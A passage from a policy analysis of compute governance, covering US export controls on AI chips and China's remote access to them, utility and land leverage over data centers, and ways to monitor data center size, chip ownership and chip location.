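This is a low limit. By Epoch AI's overhead figures, 758 H200s and the equipment around them would draw about one megawatt before cooling, less than a hundredth of the average for the sites it tracks. Two racks of Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit. The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large. Unlike a cap in megawatts, the new limit will not loosen as chips improve.

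An operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects comments on how this will work and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

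Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". The government has no practical way of taking back chips in a foreign building, so it is threatening to withhold the next ones. That threat should matter more to a cloud company trying to keep up with its competitors than to one content with its current hardware.

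Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. The exemption lets Chinese shopping and video companies carry on their ordinary business abroad, but the same chips can also be used for advanced AI models, so enforcement requires knowing what a company is doing with them.

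The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to someone who could not lawfully buy them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or stricter licensing.

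The rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced processor is not a controlled AI chip. CSIS notes that factories used to rely largely on what the designer told them about a chip's performance. They must now presume that the chip is controlled unless one of a few forms of evidence shows otherwise, and designers from countries that face a licence requirement have fewer options than before. The rule also finally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

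Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Chip controls evidently have powerful backers outside the agency that runs them, but the episode also makes it harder to predict who will decide the next change.

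Parts of the rule may be open to challenge, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legal status of earlier data-center deals "contestable". In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS explicit power over access to chips through the cloud, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. BIS would then no longer have to regulate rentals indirectly through the hardware.

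Export controls also don't cover sales within the United States, and Chinese companies may still build data centers there and use them from abroad, as the chip research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

Even so, suppliers reacted at once. By early December Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver servers the customers had ordered. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues collected these details from press reports, and some of the caution may fade as companies obtain licences. But a few companies stopped a large flow of hardware within about two weeks, and it is hard to imagine that happening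 in an industry with thousands of suppliers.

### Nvidia stops its licensed sales

After the January opening, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them and that its forecast included no further sales. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

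Political pressure in Washington is one possible explanation. Another is that the chips were not reaching customers. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the Chinese government was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

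An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stock in Hong Kong amounts to 600,000 H100 equivalents. At its rate in late 2025, Huawei would need more than a year to ship that much computing power. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls. Only Beijing was keeping them from their buyers.

The United States offered chips with conditions, and China largely turned them away at the border, even though its companies wanted more computing power. The Chinese government may have been bargaining for better terms, or it may have preferred a protected market for Chinese chips to a supply the United States could cut off again. Either way, it thought it had an acceptable alternative, which makes it harder to trade chips for promises.

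### How many chips reach China anyway?

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they were first sent. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China. Servers made in Taiwan and resold to China through a third country would produce this mismatch.

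Ordinary servers, which need no licence, account for some of the gap. But the servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much. The analysts count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026.

At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, $11 billion would buy a little under 0.4 gigawatts, or about a quarter of the larger figure. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data. Its analysts believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the estimate, which is a reason for some caution, though its clients would notice if its supply figures were badly wrong.

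If 1.5 gigawatts refers to total site power, the same overhead figures give roughly 880,000 H200s or 610,000 B200s, equivalent to between 0.9 and 1.4 million H100s. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, so the diverted chips amount to four to six weeks of its output, or about two years of Huawei's at its pace that quarter. Diversion on this scale adds substantially to China's supply while barely affecting the American supply.

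The number of chips China has lost to the controls is harder to estimate, because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Nvidia reported in late 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. The same share of its shipments two years later would have been 590,000 to 740,000 H100 equivalents a quarter. At that rate, all the diverted chips would replace about 1 to 2.5 quarters of lost sales. The real loss may have been smaller, since Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone and China might have favoured its own suppliers anyway. Renting also made up for some of the loss until November.

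The gap between individual companies is similar. A large Chinese internet company received 10,000 H200s, while Amazon was running roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic a year earlier. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H200, so Amazon's chips had more than thirty times the computing power of those H200s. The Chinese companies have other chips too, but they would need many more than these H200s to match that computing power.

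Withholding has partly worked, making advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China but not unobtainable. A leak of this size may be tolerable if the goal is to slow a whole country's AI industry. A safety rule that depended on keeping one developer below, say, 50,000 chips would be much less secure, because a small part of the diverted supply would be enough to put that developer over the limit.

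### Do the reversals weaken the lever?

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that governments used to change export controls when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and did not use them to bargain. The H200 decision, by contrast, followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In the same month, the House voted to restrict cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the two moves sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve.

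Nvidia, the company at the centre of the export controls, is also unusually close to the people who set them. According to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026), the board was under pressure from Trump, who owns between $11 million and $55 million of the company's stock, when it reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. The White House says that outside institutions manage the president's investments and that neither Trump nor his family can direct them. Members of both parties objected to Huang's return and urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop lawfully exported chips from being redirected to China.

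If companies expect the rules to change, a chipmaker has reason to lobby rather than adjust to them, and a Chinese buyer has reason to stock up while it can. The Chinese government also has reason to support Huawei, whatever Washington decides this year.

Defenders of the controls look at the longer trend. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* calls the controls critical to preserving the American advantage in AI. Morrison Foerster sees a steady expansion since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Even the January rule kept the presumption of denial for chips above its ceiling, which include every Nvidia generation after the H200's. The 2023 headquarters test stayed in force when the rule that had incorporated it was repealed, and the November rule closed most of the rental route.

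The defenders are right about the hardware. Few licensed H200s reached Chinese companies before the sales stopped, so the most criticised reversal had little effect on China's computing power. Diversion and renting probably mattered more, and both went on under the stricter and looser policies alike.

But the critics' argument is stronger when the aim is to get a developer to accept terms. A government that wants to deny a developer chips only has to keep refusing sales, and an occasional lapse lets some chips through. A government that wants an obligation in return has to convince the developer that refusing will mean no chips and that complying will mean a reliable supply. A developer that saw the H20 restricted and released within four months, and the H200 licensed and then no longer available within a year, has little reason to believe either. It might accept an easy condition for chips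 it can have immediately, but it would be foolish to reorganise its research around a promise of chips in three years' time.

Congress could make both the threat to withhold chips and the promise to supply them more credible by passing a law, because a law is harder to reverse than an agency's rule. One pending bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. That would make it harder for a president to relax the controls as part of a trade deal, but also harder to promise a foreign developer that it will get chips if it meets the terms.

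## Can a government withhold electricity or a site?

American utilities and grid operators often make large data centers wait for power, and occasionally turn one away, because lines are full, upgrades are expensive or a project looks speculative. Under current law, they would struggle to refuse a developer because of what its AI models might do. Governments have more freedom over land they own, and for six months in 2025 the US government planned to use that freedom to get AI models evaluated.

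### How a data center gets its power

Suppose a developer wants 300 megawatts for a new site in Ohio, where PJM runs the regional grid. Other regions have different forms and deadlines, but the stages are much the same.

The developer first sends a request for electricity to the local utility, which usually also owns the nearby transmission lines. Since the developer may have sent similar requests elsewhere, the utility may want proof that the project is real, such as control of the land or a deposit.

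The utility's engineers then study what the new demand would do to the grid, for example whether lines would overheat or the voltage would become unstable. PJM checks separately that the local plans would not harm the wider network. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, requires up to three additional studies for a large load. It charges a $10,000 application fee, and the deposits can exceed $300,000, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). (FERC is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.)

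The studies show which lines, substations and transformers need upgrades. Under PJM's rules, a customer that requests new transmission service pays for any upgrade its request makes necessary. But when a utility adds a data center to the demand it already serves, it can spread the cost of local upgrades over everyone in its zone. Buckeye, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in one zone, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

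Next, the developer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement, which sets the amount of power, the payments and the technical rules for the site. Construction can take years, partly because of the long wait for transformers. The utility turns on the supply once its equipment has passed testing and a local inspector has approved the wiring. Power demand then rises as the developer installs chips.

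The utility can still restrict the site's power later, in an emergency or on terms the customer has accepted. Google, for example, has agreed with several utilities to cut its data centers' demand by up to a gigawatt when the grid is short of power.

| Stage | Who can refuse or delay | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Local permits | city or county council, state environmental agency | zoning, noise, water use, air pollution from generators |
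| Request | utility | incomplete application, no control of the land, no deposit |
| Study | utility, grid operator | lack of capacity, risk to reliability, a long queue |
| Upgrades | utility, state utility commission | disputes over cost, permits for new lines, late equipment |
| Agreement | utility, state utility commission | missing financial guarantees, terms outside the approved rates |
| Energization | utility, local inspector | failed tests, unsafe wiring |
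| Curtailment | grid operator, utility | power shortage, overloaded lines, agreed interruptions |

Delays can last for years. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because its transmission system was nearly full. It resumed only after state regulators approved terms in July 2025 that require large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. Pending requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of them had been speculative.

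### Why AI safety is a weak ground for refusal

A utility gets an exclusive territory and in return must serve everyone there who pays the approved rates and follows reasonable rules. State laws generally forbid undue discrimination between customers, but a utility may set different terms for customers whose costs or effects on the grid differ. Ohio could justify special terms for data centers because a large one that never opens leaves other customers paying for the power lines built for it. But two data centers with the same pattern of demand cost the same to serve, even if one trains a dangerous model and the other stores photographs. A utility would have trouble defending a decision to refuse only one of them.

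Federal regulators have a similar problem. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), a civil rights organisation wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid the companies it regulated from discriminating in employment. The Supreme Court held that the commission's duty to serve the public interest covered only the purposes of its own statutes, chiefly plentiful energy at reasonable prices, and not the general welfare. The commission could therefore consider discrimination only where it raised the companies' costs. An AI safety condition from FERC would invite the same objection.

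Refusing electricity can be difficult even on reliability grounds. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when it has enough transmission lines and power plants to serve them reliably. FERC denied the complaint because the monitor had not met the burden of proof, according to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), a summary for New York's grid reliability council. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that FERC was already considering the same issues in other cases. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM lacked ways to moderate demand growth, but he opposed "rationing" connections and wanted new power plants sooner.

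State legislators could change this by requiring utilities to wait for an AI safety certificate before turning on the power, as they already wait for the electrical inspector's approval. A body with the right expertise would issue the certificate, so the utility would not have to judge any models.

Any such law would have to respect the division between federal and state authority. FERC regulates interstate transmission, including how grid operators study a large load and decide which upgrades it needs. States regulate retail sales, decide which companies may sell power to retail customers, and control where data centers and power plants are built. Connecting a data center usually involves both levels of government, because the data center buys its power at retail while the utility arranges transmission for it. A nationwide safety condition would therefore need an act of Congress or the cooperation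 of many states.

### FERC tries to speed up connections

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 with orders to six regional grid operators. It left open whether to make rules for the rest of the country, according to the law firm White & Case. Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, and 30 days to report on whether it would have enough generation.

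FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules were unjust and unreasonable because they set out no clear process for large loads. It suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It thought that studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days, and that fees and milestones should discourage speculative requests.

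FERC also worried that PJM had too little control over these customers once they were connected. It asked whether PJM's rules should require equipment that can disconnect a large load remotely, for instance in an emergency. SPP already requires such equipment, along with live data on the load's electricity demand. It also limits how fast that demand may rise or fall, normally to 20 megawatts a minute.

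FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026). Howland's *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (2026) reports that FERC set deadlines in July for data center reliability standards. The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm newsletter, describes a 16 July order directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes such standards, to address the risks from "computational loads". Federal electricity regulators are thus starting to treat computing as a separate category, though only because of its effects on the grid.

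The harder problem for PJM is a shortage of power plants. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts from 2024 to 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 of them. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) explains that PJM therefore proposed to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when electricity was short.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC accepted PJM's definitions of a large load and of a registry for such loads, but not the interim service with its early cuts, the Troutman Energy Report notes. The decision leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

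PJM's plan to curtail data centers failed even though it was meant to keep the power supply reliable, which is PJM's main job. A grid operator that tried to curtail them for AI safety reasons would face the same two objections and have weaker answers to both.

FERC doesn't object to curtailment in general. On 5 June it approved a service that lets large loads in SPP connect early, for up to seven years, if they accept interruptions until enough lines or power plants are ready. It has also ordered PJM to offer new services for data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. Under one of them, PJM doesn't have to serve the data center when the grid has no spare capacity, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. Jurisdiction probably explains much of why these services fared better than PJM's rejected plan. They concern the use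 of transmission lines, which FERC clearly regulates, whereas the plan depended on whether a customer had brought new generation, and generation is mostly a matter for the states.

FERC had allowed the grid operators to request up to 90 more days to answer the June orders, and they filed proposals on 16 November, about when the longest extension would have ended. Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) that PJM offered to study large loads and new power plants in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. PJM's review would take at least four times as long as the studies FERC had in mind.

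The federal effort is meant to connect data centers sooner, so an official who wanted to withhold power from one would be working against current policy. But a standard process could make it easier to add a safety condition later, because Congress could amend a few common procedures, whereas each utility now has its own.

### Texas requires a way to disconnect

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, with few links to other states. FERC has little authority over it, so the state legislature can set most of the rules. In June 2025 Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, which covers new customers that need at least 75 megawatts at one site. The state utility commission can lower that threshold.

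The law requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that they control the site, report their backup generators, and disclose similar requests that might lead them to abandon this one.

Texas's rules on disconnection partly reflect the winter storm of February 2021, when the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts and more than 200 people died. Large customers that connect after 31 December 2025 must be set up so that the utility can cut their power when ERCOT has to shed demand. If a large customer has enough backup generation, ERCOT can order it to use that generation or reduce demand before a shortage reaches that point. The state's utility commission can also reject or attach conditions to a data center's plan to take power directly from an existing power plant.

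Senate Bill 6 does not seem to have deterred developers. By the end of 2025, ERCOT had requests from large loads for more than 200 gigawatts, though many of the proposed projects will never become data centers. For a developer in a hurry, a disconnection system and the risk of a few hours without grid power each year are a small burden. A ban on connections would presumably have had a different effect.

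Texas therefore has much of the equipment and procedure that an AI safety cut-off would need. But ERCOT's legal authority to disconnect data centers covers electricity shortages and does not extend to dangerous models.

### The government as landlord

A federal agency does not have to lease land to everyone who asks. It must follow the laws on leasing and competition, but it can choose tenants according to the government's aims, including AI safety. President Biden tried this in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 14 January 2025.

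The order told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three sites suitable for frontier AI data centers. Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do there and how they would protect the site. The agencies would then put several obligations into the leases, as far as the law allowed and national security or the public interest justified them:

- The tenant had to follow government-chosen standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered the weights of its AI models as well as its buildings and equipment.
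- The data center's owner or operator had to sign an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations, to assess national-security and other significant risks.
- Tenants had to report who was investing in the site and in the models it ran, and to exclude anyone the government considered a security risk.
- They had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, where appropriate.

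The evaluation agreement was to cover every model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the federal site. If a company had trained its best model on private land and then run it at the site, the agreement would have covered that model too. A single attractive site could therefore have given the government access to a company's most important model.

The terms required companies to cooperate with evaluations, but did not require them to delay or change a model that did badly. The terms also included expensive demands unrelated to safety, such as enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour. These demands would have made private land more attractive.

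President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, apparently before any developer had signed a lease under it. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, is meant to speed up permits and make federal land available for large projects, including data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It does not require tenants to have their models evaluated.

The Department of Energy's solicitations later in 2025 focused on whether applicants could finance and build their projects. Developers had to pay for construction, operation and removal, and arrange their own grid connections. Security rules still matter on land next to a nuclear laboratory or inside a military base, but they mainly protect the government's work.

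An executive order can set safety terms quickly because it needs no new law, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. A signed lease is more durable because it binds the tenant, and usually the government, for decades. If the agencies had moved faster, terms from 2025 might have outlasted the administration that wrote them.

### What other governments have demanded of computing companies

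Some governments have set stricter conditions than the United States for data centers and cryptocurrency miners, whose computers use large amounts of power to earn digital money. All of them did so to protect their grids, land or energy policies.

Hydro-Québec, Quebec's provincial utility, has a special tariff for blockchain computing of at least 50 kilowatts. It can make these customers cut their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. A customer who requested power for another use faces different connection costs if the utility discovers within five years that they are mining cryptocurrency. Because the tariff depends on what the computers do, it is closer to an AI safety condition than a rule based only on megawatts would be.

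The curtailment clause is a weak threat, though. Three hundred hours is 3.4 percent of a year, and the customer keeps 5 percent of its power during those hours, so it loses at most 3.3 percent of its annual electricity. An AI developer could pause a training run for that long and finish it a little later. Curtailment with an annual limit helps a grid meet demand on cold evenings, but a developer would not accept a burdensome obligation to avoid it.

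Quebec also set a precedent for changing the duty to serve. Since 2023, Hydro-Québec has had no automatic obligation to supply new projects of 5 megawatts or more. A provincial minister decides which of them get power, based on grid capacity and the projects' economic, social and environmental effects. This discretion is probably broad enough for the minister to consider AI safety too.

British Columbia's government stopped new electricity connections for cryptocurrency miners for 18 months from December 2022. Conifex Timber, which had planned to supply mining sites, argued in court that this was unduly discriminatory and lost in 2024. American courts need not follow the ruling, but it suggests that a government can single out a type of computing if it acts openly and under a suitable law.

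For several years, Ireland's grid operator offered almost no new data center connections around Dublin. The energy regulator's later connection policy requires new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand, and to support new renewable power. A developer can satisfy these conditions with money and engineering. Proving that a model is safe is harder, because experts disagree about what would count as proof.

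Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 and now allocates capacity by competition. Its latest round offers at least 200 megawatts, with more for projects that use new sources of green energy. Because the government already compares applicants on their merits, it could add safety to the criteria without redesigning the system. But Singapore is small, and developers that don't win capacity there can build across the border in Malaysia.

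A government can cut off electricity quickly, as Kazakhstan did to cryptocurrency miners. Many miners had moved there for cheap power after China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. In January 2022, with the grid under strain, the state grid operator cut off their power, and some miners shipped their machines abroad. The government took little political risk, since miners employed few people and other customers blamed them for the shortages. A government that has courted AI companies for their investment would find it harder to cut them off.

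### Chips are a stock, electricity is a flow

Once a buyer has a chip, it can use the chip for years without the seller's help. Export controls therefore limit the growth of a developer's computing power more than its current size. Suppose a developer buys the same number of chips each year and keeps each one for five years. If the government stops all further sales, four-fifths of the chips will still be running a year later. (A fast-growing developer would lose an even smaller share, because most of its chips would be new.)

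A data center needs a continuous supply of electricity because it can store only a little. A government with authority over that supply could affect all the chips at a site on the same day, including smuggled chips and those the developer bought before any rule existed. It could also cut only part of the power, or restore it once the developer complied. Controls built into chips, such as operating licences that expire, could eventually give chip export controls some of the same advantages.

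Ignoring a threat to cut power would be expensive for a developer. If a lost year costs around $6 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt site loses about $16 million for each idle day. A lease gives a landlord similar leverage over a tenant, although eviction takes much longer than cutting power.

Backup generators weaken the threat at first. Many large data centers have enough diesel generators to run the whole site and enough fuel for a day or two. After that they depend on deliveries. The 300-megawatt site in Ohio would burn about 500,000 gallons a day at full power, which is more than 50 tanker trucks. Air-quality permits usually limit such use as well. Diesel can get a developer through a short interruption but would be a poor way to defy the government for months. (A permanent power plant at the site would be a much better defence.)

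A developer with several sites could also move its most important work. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few storage drives, and a company with two hours' notice could copy them elsewhere. Cutting the power at one site would then stop the computers there, but the company would still have the model.

Cutting power to a data center may hurt other people more than the AI developer. A utility normally meters a whole site, and a cloud data center may also run services for hospitals, banks or government offices. The data center's operator might be able to shut down one customer's machines and leave the others running, but the utility cannot do that from the substation. A campus that serves a single AI developer, like the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, is an easier target.

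A sudden cut can also disrupt the grid. In July 2024, about 60 data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously after a fault on a transmission line. Demand fell by about 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to act to keep the voltage from rising too far. At SPP's limit of 20 megawatts a minute, a 300-megawatt site would need 15 minutes to shut down. That delay hardly matters in a dispute over safety obligations, but it could matter in an emergency shutdown.

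In the United States, electricity's advantage as leverage over AI developers is still mostly theoretical. Utilities normally disconnect paying customers only for hazards, breaches of contract or shortages. The Energy Secretary has emergency powers over the grid, but they are mainly meant to get electricity delivered. To use electricity as leverage, a legislature would have to specify in advance which violations justify a cut, who decides, and how the developer can appeal. Ideally, it would also require dedicated circuits for large AI clusters, so that the utility could reduce their power without shutting down other computing, such as a hospital's records system.

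## Can regulators see how much is being used, and for what?

A condition on chips or electricity gives little leverage if nobody can check whether the developer complies. A regulator might want to know whether a site exists, how much computing capacity it has, who uses it and what they run on it. Electricity use is good evidence that a large site exists and of how big it is, while chip records are better for finding the owner. Neither reveals much about what is being run, although research from autumn 2026 suggests that very fast power measurements could distinguish AI training from other uses.

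### What the utility knows

The local utility is usually among the first to hear of a new data center, through the developer's request for power. Once the site is connected, the meter records consumption for billing, often every 15 minutes or every hour. A regulator with access to those records hardly needs satellites to find a site on the grid. (The utility's meter misses any power that the site generates for itself.)

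Getting access to the data is harder. Utilities generally keep customer data confidential, and the applicant may be a property company that an AI regulator wouldn't recognize. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. It dropped the survey within weeks, after an industry group and the mining company Riot sued.

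Permit records are easier to get. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so data centers normally need air-quality permits, and many local governments put the applications online. The applications list the generators and their capacity, and sometimes include blueprints. Since the backup generators can often power the whole site, their combined capacity is a rough guide to its peak demand.

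### Measuring a data center from above

Outsiders can find data centers without a utility's help. Epoch AI does so using news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county for newly cleared land and spotted buildings like those at Amazon's Indiana campus. Rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

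The fans also help to measure it. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates the power of the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

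The researchers counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model put the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most estimates are less exact. Manufacturers' specifications imply that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large where it could check. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can make an estimate badly wrong. For example, the model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin that was far too small for that much power. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of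 Trainium chips.

Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. That is impressive for a small group working mostly from public sources, and an intelligence agency could presumably do better. But the group looks for large sites first, so it has probably missed many small ones.

Regulators can also use images to check what companies say about their projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork still looked incomplete in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis,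 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when, according to the federation, the company had permission for 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

Ordinary images are less useful for monitoring a data center once it is finished, because little changes on the outside. Thermal images help somewhat because working equipment gives off heat. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, with enough detail to show activity in its cooling systems and substations. The site uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com. It is a bitcoin mine, but an observer could not tell from the heat that its chips were not training an AI model.

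Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

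The number of places to search also grows. One estimate that the two authors cite gives 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude that satellites can find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 chips, but might miss even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if they are concealed.

### What chip records add

A chip designer knows who bought its chips, which satellite images can't show. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Chinese owners held about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

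The owner may not be the user, because developers rent much of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the site's IT power at 237 megawatts and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100 equivalents. It names Google as the owner of the chips but marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Outsiders who can't be sure which part of Google uses a site that big will struggle to identify the users of a data center with dozens of tenants.

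A cloud provider can usually tell how much computing a customer uses and for what, because it already records, for billing, which chips each customer uses, for how many hours, and how they connect to one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of monitoring as possible now, and identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out, as possible soon. A provider could also warn the government when a customer's chip-hours approach a set limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer can divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total, and a developer that owns its chips has no provider to report on it.

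The November export rule gives sellers a reason to ask about their customers' customers too. Most of what they learn stays in company files unless they give it to the government in a licence application or under a reporting duty.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Both schemes depended on companies' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that no government it examined had set up an independent technical way to check them.

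### Finding out where a chip is

Sales records go out of date when someone resells the chips. Inspectors can visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to check that no one removes any. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as possible immediately if the inspectors have access to the site.

Alternatively, the chip can report its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its location.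 A slow connection makes the chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

The method's weak point is the key, because someone who extracts it from the chip can answer from a computer near the server while the chip is on another continent. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect that chips will need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method. Its accuracy is also limited. A check accurate to within a few hundred kilometres could show that a chip sent to Malaysia had turned up in Beijing, but could easily confuse a site in Singapore with one across the border in Johor.

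US law does not yet require any of this. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 and still pending in late November 2026, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips and require exporters to tell BIS when they learn that chips have been diverted. A mandate would help most with new chips, because older ones would need a software update that smugglers have no reason to install.

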